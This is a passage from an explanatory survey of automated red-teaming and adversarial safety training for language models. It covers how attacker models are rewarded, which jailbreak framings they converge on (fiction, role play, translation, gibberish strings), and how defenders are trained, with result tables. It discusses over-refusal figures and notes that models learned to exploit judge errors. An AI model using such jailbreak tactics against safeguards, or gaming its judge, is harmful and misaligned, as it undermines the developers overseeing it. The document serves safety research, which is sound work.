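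Multiplying scores can also leave an attacker early in training with nothing to learn from, because a zero on any one score makes the whole reward zero. Beutel and colleagues multiplied most of their rewards together but kept the least important one, a penalty for long attacks, between 0.5 and 1, since rewards too close to zero hurt training. AdvGRPO and SEMA multiply an intent score by the *sum* of scores for harm and detail, so the attacker must stay on topic but can still earn some reward for a harmful reply that lacks detail.

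### Rewarding variety

An attacker with an accurate reward may still settle on one trick, as the first language models trained as attackers did. In 2022, Perez and colleagues prompted a language model to attack a chatbot, and 3.7% of its questions drew an offensive reply. After reinforcement learning, over 40% did, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it were so effective. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model lowered the success rate but made the questions more varied. The resulting questions were about as difficult and varied as those of the paid adversaries.

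Beutel and colleagues first used a language model to produce thousands of goals, each with its own scoring question, and then trained the attacker to reach them. The attacker could still ask for different things in similar ways, so they had it make several attempts at each goal and rewarded it for making each attempt different from the earlier ones.

To measure the difference, they turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. They removed the part of the embedding that reflected the goals, leaving mainly the style, and set the reward to 1 minus the attack's similarity to the closest earlier attempt. They needed the length penalty because the attacker could otherwise look original by adding irrelevant text.

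The results below are for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo, with the moderation filter as the judge. Higher variety scores mean the attacks differed more from one another.

| Attacker | Success | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Trained on the filter's verdict | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Trained on specific goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
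| Trained on goals and variety of style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The variety reward made attacks more diverse but modestly less successful, though results differed considerably between training runs. The scores may also overstate real variety, since Beutel and colleagues found another method's attacks fairly uniform when they read them, even though it scored 0.21 for style. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* reports that a variety reward sometimes improved both variety and success on unfamiliar goals, but made training less stable and ruined some runs.

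AdvGRPO's attackers nearly always presented the request as research for a thriller or crime novel. A bonus for unpredictable tokens added documentaries and training courses as pretexts, but it also cut attack success from 83.9% to 73.4%, and most attacks still placed the request inside a fictional or professional scenario. *Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests rewarding new strategies directly, since a reward for success alone gives the attacker no reason to leave a strategy that works.

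### How much training improves an attacker

AdvGRPO trained attackers against GPT-4.1, with another copy of GPT-4.1 as the judge. A different judge scored the following success rates, which are for the standard HarmBench requests. In the multi-turn tests, the attacker could send up to five messages and adapt each one to the previous reply.

| Attacker | One turn | Up to five turns |
|---|---|---|
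| Qwen2.5 7B, unmodified | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, trained | 69.5% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, unmodified | 33.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, trained | 79.5% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, refusals removed | 25.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, refusals removed | 14.0% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, refusals removed | 6.5% | 11.5% |

Training more than doubled the one-turn success of both Qwen attackers. Some of the further gain from extra turns may come from having more chances to draw a harmful reply, though adapting to the defender's replies probably helped too. SEMA, which plans all its messages before the conversation starts, reached 84.5% with the same 14-billion-parameter base model, compared with AdvGRPO's 91.0%. On AdvBench, the set of requests both systems trained on, SEMA was slightly ahead, 92.5% to 90.0%. *Learning to Attack and Defend* takes this difference between the two results as a sign that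 learning to respond to the defender carries over better to new requests.

The attackers also worked on models they had not trained against. Against Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the larger attacker succeeded on 61% to 69% of HarmBench requests in one turn and on 82% to 89% over several turns. These three models are small, and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so the figures do not show how well the attacker would do against the best-defended models of late 2026.

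Models that had only had their refusals removed did poorly. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was slightly less successful without its refusals than in its unmodified form. The modified GPT-4o did little better over five turns than in one, although it reached 35.5% with Crescendo, a published method that escalates a conversation gradually. Removing refusals makes a model willing to write any attack but doesn't teach it which attacks work, and these models had never been rewarded for successful attacks.

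## How the defender learns from the attacks found

A successful attack gives the developer a prompt and a bad reply. To train the defender on them, the developer also has to indicate what it should have done. Developers usually do this by giving the defender a good reply to copy, giving it a good and a bad reply to compare, or scoring the replies it writes.

### Copying a good reply

In supervised fine-tuning, the defender learns to reproduce a good reply $y$ to the attack $x$. Training lowers the loss $-\ln\pi(y\mid x)$, where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability the defender gives to that reply. For the short story about a con artist, $y$ could be the story without the full text of the email.

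Each attack needs a good reply for the defender to train on. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) added an instruction before each jailbreak and had a second model, Llama 3 8B, write the refusal. For Meta's *MART* system, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) selected the best of the defender's own replies, using one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. In one example, the defender curtly refused to write a tweet claiming that everyone in San Francisco takes hard drugs. The refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so they left it out of the training set.

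Selection fails when the defender produces no good replies. In the first round, few of the MART defender's replies passed both thresholds. Ge and colleagues got better replies by adding a safety warning to the prompt, then trained the defender to give those replies without the warning.

### Comparing a good reply with a bad one

Preference training also uses the bad reply. The most common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

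$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $y^+$ is the good reply, $y^-$ the bad one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before training and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss depends only on how much the good reply has gained relative to the bad one, so it can fall while both become less likely. Suppose each reply starts with a probability of 10%, and training cuts the good one to 5% and the bad one to 1%. With $\beta=1$, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.18. But the good reply is now half as likely as before, and 14 percentage points of probability have moved to other replies, some of which may be harmful.

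*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) shows this happening in safety training. Training Llama 3 8B with DPO to refuse unsafe prompts reduced its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. The preference pairs responsible were mostly those whose two replies had similar internal representations in the model, and removing them largely prevented the drop. Preference training is therefore safer when the good and bad replies differ clearly.

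### Scoring the defender's own replies

Reinforcement learning needs no pre-written replies, only a judge to score what the defender produces. But as with attackers, a defender trained with GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all its replies earn the same reward. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that the advantage formula then divides zero by zero, and that standard software sets all the advantages to zero.

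If the defender refuses an attack with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ sampled replies get the same verdict is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

If the defender refuses half the time, the chance that all six replies get the same reward, which gives no training signal, is about 3%. If it refuses once in a hundred times, the chance is 94%. The attacks it most needs to learn to refuse therefore produce a signal least often. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the largest possible update grows with the spread of the rewards and peaks when half the replies succeed. For six replies, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 6 if three replies are refusals, 4.5 if one is, and 0 if none are.

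A prompt without a reward signal can still affect training through the penalty for drifting from the original model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved either every time or never in 512 tries. On these problems the penalty dominated the update, so training mainly kept the model close to the original.

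*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several remedies. DAPO detects groups with identical rewards and samples again, while GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them. Skipping saves computation, but a defender that falls for an attack every time still needs to learn from it.

CHASE, the system of Markasserithodi and colleagues, combines reinforcement learning with copying. Its defender initially refused nearly all the plain harmful requests and complied with nearly all the attacker's rewrites, so the replies within most groups varied little. The reward is 0 for complying and between 0.55 and 1 for refusing, depending on the quality of the refusal. These graded scores let the defender learn from groups in which every reply is a refusal, but not from groups in which every reply complies. GRPO still raised refusals of the rewrites from 0% to 48%, presumably because the samples included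 an occasional refusal. The researchers then sampled many more replies and fine-tuned the defender on the best refusal for each rewrite. If a rewrite had drawn no refusals, another model wrote one.

### Why a defender may refuse everything

Suppose every training prompt is harmful, and the defender gets a reward of 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one. A defender that ignores the prompt and always refuses then gets the maximum reward.

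Adding harmless prompts helps only if there are enough of them. Suppose 5% of the prompts are harmless, and refusing one of those scores 0. A defender that refuses everything then averages 0.95, while one that resists 90% of attacks and answers 95% of harmless prompts averages only 0.90. If half the prompts are harmless, the first defender averages 0.50 and the second 0.93.

The harmless prompts also have to resemble the attacks. Markasserithodi and colleagues included ordinary harmless requests in the last stage of training, and their defender answered all 100 new ones. But it complied with only 44.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which sound dangerous, and with 8% of those set in games or fiction. Their attacker had relied heavily on fictional framings, and the defender had learned to treat fiction as a sign of an attack.

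A direct remedy for over-refusal is to train on harmless prompts that look harmful. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) used 200 prompts from XSTest alongside 4,500 ordinary requests and 5,000 harmful ones, and Wang and colleagues also trained on XSTest. A developer who trains on XSTest needs a different test for over-refusal, because the model has already seen those prompts. An attacker that makes harmless requests look harmful, as in the self-play system of Liu and colleagues, can supply new examples throughout training.

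Developers can also reward helpfulness directly. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trained a small reasoning model called SEAR on both harmful and harmless prompts, and scored its answers to the harmless ones for helpfulness. On harmful prompts, they rewarded the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and for then giving a safe answer. They argue that a model can better recognise the innocent reading of an ambiguous request after thinking through the dangerous one.

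At first Kim and Kumar added the two rewards and applied the total to the whole output. The reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately solved this. SEAR then had the best balance of safety and compliance among the open models of its size that they tested. The approach would be risky if users could read the reasoning, because it contains harmful material even when the answer is safe.

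Penalizing the defender for moving away from the original model limits over-refusal too, since the original usually answers harmless requests. But if the penalty applies to every prompt, it also limits the changes the developer wants on harmful ones. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* therefore keeps the defender close to the original only on harmless inputs, by training it to copy the original model's replies.

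### Safe partial answers

The remedies so far still treat most requests as ones to answer or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* how OpenAI changed this for GPT-5. They asked an earlier model, o3, for the current, wiring and battery needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. The model gave full instructions when the question read like a technical exercise, but refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly. Training had taught it to judge the user's apparent intent, which is easy to disguise.

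GPT-5 could instead give a complete answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, or a refusal that suggests safe alternatives. The reward for each reply was

$$r=h\times s,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both from 0 to 1. Suppose full instructions score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a curt refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general advice on firework safety scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the defender has a reason to do more than refuse. Intermediate safety scores for minor violations also give reinforcement learning differences to work with when no reply is perfect.

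Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training by testing two otherwise matched models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with the new method gave safer replies when a request could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and was about as safe as the other model when the request was plainly malicious. Its remaining failures were less severe, and its safe replies were more helpful. Because the prompts were samples of real use, the results are weaker evidence about an attacker who keeps trying.

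### Rounds of attack and repair

Training in rounds is the slower form of the loop but the simplest to organise. The developer freezes the defender while collecting attacks.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, used this approach at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to see whether they could nearly eliminate one kind of failure. A language model continued short pieces of fan fiction by one sentence, and a classifier had to block any continuation that introduced an injury. The classifier started with 166,210 labelled examples. Ziegler and colleagues then attacked it in three ways, retraining after each:

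- Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe, producing 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased these, and the researchers kept versions that still fooled the classifier, adding 12,514 examples after labelling.
- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score. This added 4,904 examples.

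Training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. The classifier's performance on ordinary continuations did not measurably change. It missed 2 of 2,447 injuries and wrongly blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences both before and after training. Blocking so many did little harm, since the system could generate another sentence, and readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones.

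The team later said that its first announcement had been too positive. It had aimed for a system with no detectable failures, but failures still appeared in random samples. One researcher needed about 40 minutes to get a sentence containing "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly" past the final classifier. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising telltale signs of the contractors' attacks. Contractors had mostly submitted borderline injuries and reused tactics that worked, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool. The team thought that more frequent updates and more blatant examples might have worked better, so it did not regard the project as proof that the method fails.

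### MART and R2D2

MART replaced the human attackers with a language model. Ge and colleagues started both the attacker and the defender from a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model and gave the attacker about 1,700 human-written prompts. In each round, the attacker wrote variations on prompts that had worked before and trained on the new successes, while the defender trained on its own best replies. The table gives the share of replies that the safety reward model scored as unsafe.

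| Prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the same human-written set | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's test prompts | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| Attacker's new prompts | | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The reward model may have overstated the improvement because it had also selected the training replies. Human raters found that unsafe replies to the held-out prompts fell by about half, from 17.2% to 8.0%, whereas the reward model measured an 85% drop. Helpfulness fell by 3% to 4% between the first and last rounds. Ge and colleagues stopped after the fourth round because the attacker was finding too few failures to train on. They suggested adding other attack methods or human attackers, since a defender that resists one attacker can still be vulnerable to others.

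*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2, which updates its attacks throughout training instead of waiting for the next round. Its attacker is GCG, the search for gibberish strings, which took about 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with 7 billion parameters. To save time, Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 attacks. At each training step, they improved eight of these with five steps of search, then updated the defender. They replaced a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the attacks varied.

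For an attack $x$ that aims for the harmful opening $t$, the defender's loss was

$$-\ln\big(1-\pi(t\mid x)\big)-\ln\pi(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)+L_{\text{chat}}.$$

The first term makes the harmful opening less likely, the second makes a fixed refusal more likely, and the third trains the defender on ordinary conversations. The first term is 2.3 if the defender gives the harmful opening a probability of 0.9, but only 0.1 if that probability is 0.1.

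GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against a model trained with R2D2 for 16 hours on eight processors, compared with 31.8% against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. R2D2 improved resistance to every attack tested, but less so to attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training might need to include several different attacks.

R2D2 could also cause over-refusal, despite its training on ordinary conversations. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) gave the R2D2 model 5,700 questions from a test called MMLU, and the model refused 308. Zephyr 7B, a comparable model without the adversarial training, refused none. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) counted only 14 and 10 refusals on MMLU from two other models trained with R2D2, so the amount of over-refusal seems to depend on the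 model or the details of training.

### An attacker that starts from published research

Wang and colleagues gave their attacker a starting set of techniques, which GPT-4o had extracted from ten papers on jailbreaks. These included hiding requests in computer code and putting them in the past tense. The attacker, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, applied the techniques to 4,000 harmful goals, studied its failures and proposed new approaches. The researchers then trained it on the attacks that succeeded. The first defender was trained with Circuit Breakers, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

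The researchers tested each pair on 100 new goals, with eight attacks per goal, and counted a goal as reached if any of the eight succeeded.

| Defender | Before the attacker adapts | After it adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 73% |
| After one round | 4% | 9% |
| After two rounds | 7% | Not tested |

The attacker's methods changed as the defender improved. Fiction and role play made up about a quarter of successful strategies in the first round and less than 5% in the second, when neutral technical language and indirect questions became more common. One new strategy split a request into a series of innocent-looking questions, much like multi-turn attacks, which the ten papers did not cover. The attacker's success rate against a separate model not used in training also rose from 39% to 60%, so the attacker was learning more than the first defender's particular weaknesses.

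The final 7% success rate understates how vulnerable the second defender is, because the attacker had trained only against earlier versions. In the previous round, training the attacker further had raised its success rate from 4% to 9%.

Wang and colleagues also tried published attacks that they had not used to prepare the attacker. The original defender already resisted most of them, which left little room for improvement. The exception was Simple Adaptive Attack, which combines a handwritten template with a search for an effective ending. Its success rate fell from 100% to 96% after one round and 38% after two. The practical gain is uncertain because these figures come from a rule-based judge, and a language-model judge had counted most attacks on the original defender as failures.

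The average score on tests of general ability barely changed, from 56.2% before training to 56.3% after. But scores on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4% to 68.5%, and scores on following detailed instructions fell from 60.1% to 54.1%. A large gain on one programming test helped offset these losses.

### Does the defender always lag behind?

When training proceeds in rounds, the defender lags behind the attacker, which Markasserithodi and colleagues call the "adaptive gap". Each round narrows the gap, but the attacker can widen it again. In MART, the attacker's success rate rose slightly in the second round even though the defender had become safer on the human-written prompts. Long rounds also waste effort, as the Redwood team found when its contractors kept using the same tactics against a classifier that had not yet learned to stop them.

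Shorter rounds reduce the delay, and training both models at the same time reduces it further. But the pause between rounds has practical advantages. Wang and colleagues chose supervised training on refusals for its "simplicity and stability". They also restarted from the original defender in each round to limit forgetting, which is harder when both models are changing continuously.

Rounds are easier to audit as well. Each round produces a fixed set of attacks and good replies, and a saved version of the defender. A developer can read the examples before training on them, remove those the judge got wrong, and test the new version against the old one. If the new version refuses too many harmless requests, the developer can go back to the previous version and change the data.

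## Training attacker and defender at the same time

In co-training, the attacker and defender learn in a single run, adapting to each other without a pause between rounds. Four recent systems, Self-RedTeam, AdvGame, MAGIC and AdvGRPO, do this with language models. Their defenders are open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest models. All four have trained a defender from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which allows a rough comparison.

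### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, a self-play system by Liu and colleagues, a single model plays both attacker and defender. It reasons before each move, and neither its opponent nor the judge sees the reasoning. This lets the attacker plan a disguise without revealing it and lets the defender consider whether a request is a trick. Play starts with 26,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful. The judge is a classifier called WildGuard.

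The game is zero-sum, apart from small rewards for following the format and keeping the seed's intent. This could cause trouble when one model learns from both roles. Suppose the attacker usually wins early in training, so its rewards average $+1$ and the defender's average $-1$. If the update compared every output with the overall average of 0, it would make nearly everything the attacker wrote more likely and nearly everything the defender wrote less likely, including the defender's best replies. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues compare each output only with others from the same role, a step they found critical.

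Self-play with hidden reasoning lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to everyday instructions over GPT-4o's. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, this win rate fell from 36.9% to 21.0%, but it was 37.7% after self-play without hidden reasoning. Liu and colleagues raised the win rate to 38.1% by mixing in ordinary fine-tuning on 30,000 of the original model's own answers. This also made the defender less safe, raising attack success on WildJailbreak from 27.2% to 37.2%.

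On this model, the version without hidden reasoning did better than the repaired version on most safety tests, so the value of the reasoning is doubtful. The reasoning may matter more on Llama 3.1 8B. After self-play without hidden reasoning, that model answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, compared with 93.6% after the full method, though the full method also includes the extra fine-tuning.

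Liu and colleagues trained another copy of the 14-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of attacks to see what self-play adds. Both trained defenders in the table below had the extra fine-tuning. The first four columns give attack success. WildGuardTest is another collection of jailbreaks.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
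| Original | 13.1% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 16.9% | 99.2% |
| Fixed attacks | 8.4% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 12.2% | 98.8% |
| Self-play | 6.4% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 8.0% | 96.9% |

Self-play helped on three of the four sets but made no difference on DAN. The defender trained on fixed attacks quickly learned to resist almost all the attacks in its training data, and Liu and colleagues interpret this as overfitting.

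Self-play also made the attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic, as classified by GPT-4o using the 35 tactics from the WildTeaming study. This attacker tended to write about a disinformation campaign regardless of the seed. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks, probably because a defender that is still learning will learn to stop a tactic the attacker uses often, and the tactic then no longer earns a reward.

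The trained defenders were more resistant to some attacks not used in training. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5% and AutoDAN's from 55.5% to 33.6%. Training helped much less against X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack in which GPT-4o plans a conversation and another model carries it out. Its success rate fell only from 88% to 80%. On the 3-billion-parameter model it fell from 88% to 62%, and on the 14-billion-parameter model from 76% to 66%. Self-RedTeam trains on single messages, so the defender gets no practice with requests spread over several turns.

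Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks because the model also had to write the attacks and learn from them. With the extra fine-tuning included, the two methods took about the same time, roughly three and a half hours for Llama 3.1 8B.

### AdvGame: two models and a judge that compares

AdvGame, the system of Paulus and colleagues, uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. Its judge chooses the better of two outputs instead of scoring each one, because language models are more reliable at comparing than at scoring. One step of training works as follows:

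1. The attacker writes two versions of a seed request, and the judge rejects any version that changes the seed's meaning.
2. The defender, which does not see the seed, writes two replies to each remaining version.
3. The judge picks the better reply in each pair. For a harmful seed this is the better deflection, and for a harmless seed it is the more helpful answer.
4. The judge compares the two versions by looking at the defender's better reply to each. For a harmful seed, the version that drew more compliance wins. For a harmless one, the version that drew more deflection wins.

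Because the last step uses the better reply, the attacker practises against a defender slightly stronger than the current one. In one example, the attacker posed as a researcher studying online marketplaces and asked which vendors had reportedly sold alcohol to minors. The defender declined to help find the vendors and suggested other ways to do the research.

AdvGame is not zero-sum, because Paulus and colleagues feared that the attacker would win by making the defender produce gibberish. Under the judge's instructions, a reply to a harmful request scores between 0 and 2 out of 10 if it is unreadable or if it answers the request in full. An attacker rewarded with the negative of this score would gain about as much from gibberish as from a full answer, and gibberish may be easier to cause. The defender would then learn to stay coherent instead of learning to recognise disguised requests.

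This problem depends on the judge. MAGIC, Wen and colleagues' system, is also zero-sum on safety, and its judge is a classifier that labels each reply as harmful or harmless and as a refusal or not. If the classifier labels gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, the attacker loses $1.0-0.5=0.5$ points when the defender answers a harmful request with gibberish, and gains $1.0+0.5=1.5$ when the defender answers it in full. The attacker then has no reason to seek gibberish. Paulus and colleagues' argument is plausible, but it is untested in their own system because their ablations do not include a zero-sum version of AdvGame.

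Both models learn by direct preference optimisation. The attacker's loss is the defender's loss from the previous section, with two versions of a seed in place of two replies. If training makes the winning version four times as likely as it was at the start and the losing one a quarter as likely, then with $\beta=0.1$ the loss falls only from 0.69 to 0.56, so moving them further apart can still lower it. If both versions change the meaning of the seed, the attacker learns nothing from that pair.

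Paulus and colleagues ran several attacks directly against the finished defenders. The table gives the attacks' success rates on HarmBench requests for Qwen2.5-7B. In the last column, AdvGame's own attacker had ten tries per request.

| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
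| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

These results are encouraging because PAIR and TAP were not used in training and could revise their prompts in response to the defender. But both write readable prompts, as AdvGame's attacker does. GCG's gibberish strings remained more successful, although AdvGame more than halved their success rate too.

The results were more mixed on Llama 3.1 8B. PAIR's success rate fell from 42.5% to 9.1%, but the DAN jailbreaks' rate fell only from 49.3% to 42.0%. The defender also answered just 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 98.8%. Paulus and colleagues think this happened because the Llama attacker was too weak to write many harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, so the defender got little training in answering them.

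Even so, this defender refused fewer harmless prompts than the one Wang, Qin and colleagues had trained in rounds from the similar Llama 3 8B. Their defender was safer, with attack success rates of 1.3% on HarmBench and 0.7% on DAN, but it answered only 11.2% of the same harmless prompts.

AdvGame used eight Nvidia H200 processors to generate text and eight to update the models, for up to 48 hours per run. Developers can also use the trained attacker to test other models.

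### What mattered most in AdvGame

Paulus and colleagues also trained versions of AdvGame with one part changed. The table gives attack success for Qwen2.5-7B on ready-made jailbreaks.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each output separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
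| No averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The fixed attacker learned to format its output correctly but not to write better jailbreaks. Attacks on WildJailbreak succeeded about twice as often as with a learning attacker, yet fixing the attacker was the least harmful of the three changes. When the judge scored outputs separately, the scores during training were better but the defender was less safe. Paulus and colleagues think the models had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

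AdvGame smooths training with running averages of the model weights, and removing them did the most damage. But averaging doesn't help with every training method. When Paulus and colleagues trained a version of AdvGame with GRPO, the averaged weights raised attack success on HarmBench from 14.9% to 33.6%. GRPO works best on outputs from the current model, whereas preference training can also learn from outputs by another version of the model.

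### MAGIC: an attacker that starts with known tricks

MAGIC first teaches the attacker known techniques, which also keeps it from refusing to write attacks. Wen and colleagues began with 440 harmful requests and 8,800 disguised versions that used 20 techniques, such as role play and persuasion. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote reasoning that could lead from each plain request to its disguised version. They trained the attacker to produce both the reasoning and the disguised request, and also trained it on 20,000 harmless requests.

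The attacker and the defender then take turns learning by GRPO. While the attacker is frozen, it writes one version of each seed, and the defender writes a group of replies for GRPO to compare. While the defender is frozen, the attacker writes a group of versions and the defender replies once to each. During this stage, the attacker began to combine techniques. In one case, it asked the defender to speak as a conspiracy theorist and translated the whole request into French.

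MAGIC reduced attack success for Qwen2.5-7B from 70.1% to 19.8% on WildJailbreak and from 32.7% to 4.3% on DAN. However, the classifier that judged these tests, Qwen3Guard, had also supplied the training rewards, so the defender may have learned to write harmful replies that Qwen3Guard misses. Wen and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks on HarmBench requests with GPT-4o as the judge. AutoDAN-Turbo, in the last column, is an agent that builds its own library of jailbreak strategies.

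| Defender | No attack | GCG | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.6% | 43.9% | 44.4% | 63.8% | 47.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-RedTeam | 19.4% | 22.5% | 31.9% | 40.0% | 30.3% | 66.9% |
| MAGIC | 13.4% | 11.3% | 25.3% | 35.6% | 24.4% | 54.7% |

MAGIC improved resistance to all of these attacks, but an attacker with a large stock of strategies still succeeded more than half the time. Multi-turn attacks were even harder to stop. X-Teaming succeeded on 94.9% of its goals against the original model and 85.4% against MAGIC, where a goal counted as a success if any of ten strategies worked. The share of individual attack prompts that worked fell from 50.7% to 43.0%.

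In the following comparison, the version with no attacker was trained on plain harmful requests, and the unprimed attacker had not been taught known attack techniques. The win rate is against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

| Version | WildJailbreak attack success | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
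| No attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Frozen attacker | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
| Unprimed attacker | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2% |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

Attacks succeeded more often against the full system than against the other three trained versions. Its advantage was that it still answered nearly all harmless requests and followed everyday instructions well. The version with no attacker refused half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, presumably because it had learned to treat elaborate requests as dangerous.

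Wen and colleagues also tried giving the defender hidden reasoning, as Self-RedTeam does. The defender then answered only 70.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts, so they let only the attacker use hidden reasoning.

### AdvGRPO: a head start for the attacker

AdvGRPO, the Microsoft system from *Learning to Attack and Defend*, switches between updating the attacker and the defender every ten steps. The attacker first trains alone until it can write effective jailbreaks. Without this initial training, the defender wins too easily, since stopping weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Nearly all the defender's replies then earn the same reward, so GRPO provides little training signal because it relies on differences in reward between replies.

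Half of the defender's training prompts are attacks and half are harmless requests. AdvGRPO gives the attacker several scores and normalises each one before adding them up. Suppose two attacks score 0.8 and 0.2 for the replies they draw, and 0.50 and 0.54 for prompt quality. If the raw scores were added, prompt quality would hardly matter. After normalisation, the reply scores become $+1$ and $-1$ and the prompt-quality scores become $-1$ and $+1$, so the developer's weights determine how much each score counts.

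The next table gives the results for a Qwen2.5-7B defender after training against attackers of two sizes.

| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 99.2% |
| 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% |
| 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 88.8% |

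Training against the larger attacker made the defender safer but also more likely to refuse harmless prompts. Each row comes from a single run, so some of the difference could be chance. General knowledge and reasoning scores hardly changed. The training ran on four Nvidia A100 processors.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* tests the parts of the method by removing them one at a time and training three times with different random seeds. Average attack success on WildJailbreak rose from 21.8% to 32.1% without the attacker's head start, and to 30.4% without separate normalisation. But the standard deviations were 16.9 and 14.9 percentage points, so three runs of each are too few to rule out chance. The evidence for the head start is somewhat better on HarmBench, where attack success rose from 4.9% to 7.1% without it and the standard deviations were 1.2 and 1.5. Switching after every step instead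 of every ten made little difference on most tests.

AdvGRPO's attackers underwent mode collapse and kept framing their attacks as thrillers. The bonus for unpredictable tokens did little to reduce this, and a larger bonus made the attacks incoherent. A second method, which adjusts the updates to keep token choices from becoming more predictable, barely changed the thriller framing or the success rate.

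*Learning to Attack and Defend* suggests that this narrow range of attacks may explain why the defender did relatively badly on DAN, where attack success fell by about 40%, compared with over 90% on WildGuardTest. The measurements of mode collapse come from attackers trained against a frozen GPT-4.1, a setup much like the one in which Liu and colleagues saw an attacker settle on one tactic. Co-training might have restored some variety, but the weak DAN result suggests it did not restore enough. One proposed remedy is to train the attacker against several defenders, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

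### Why the scores are hard to compare

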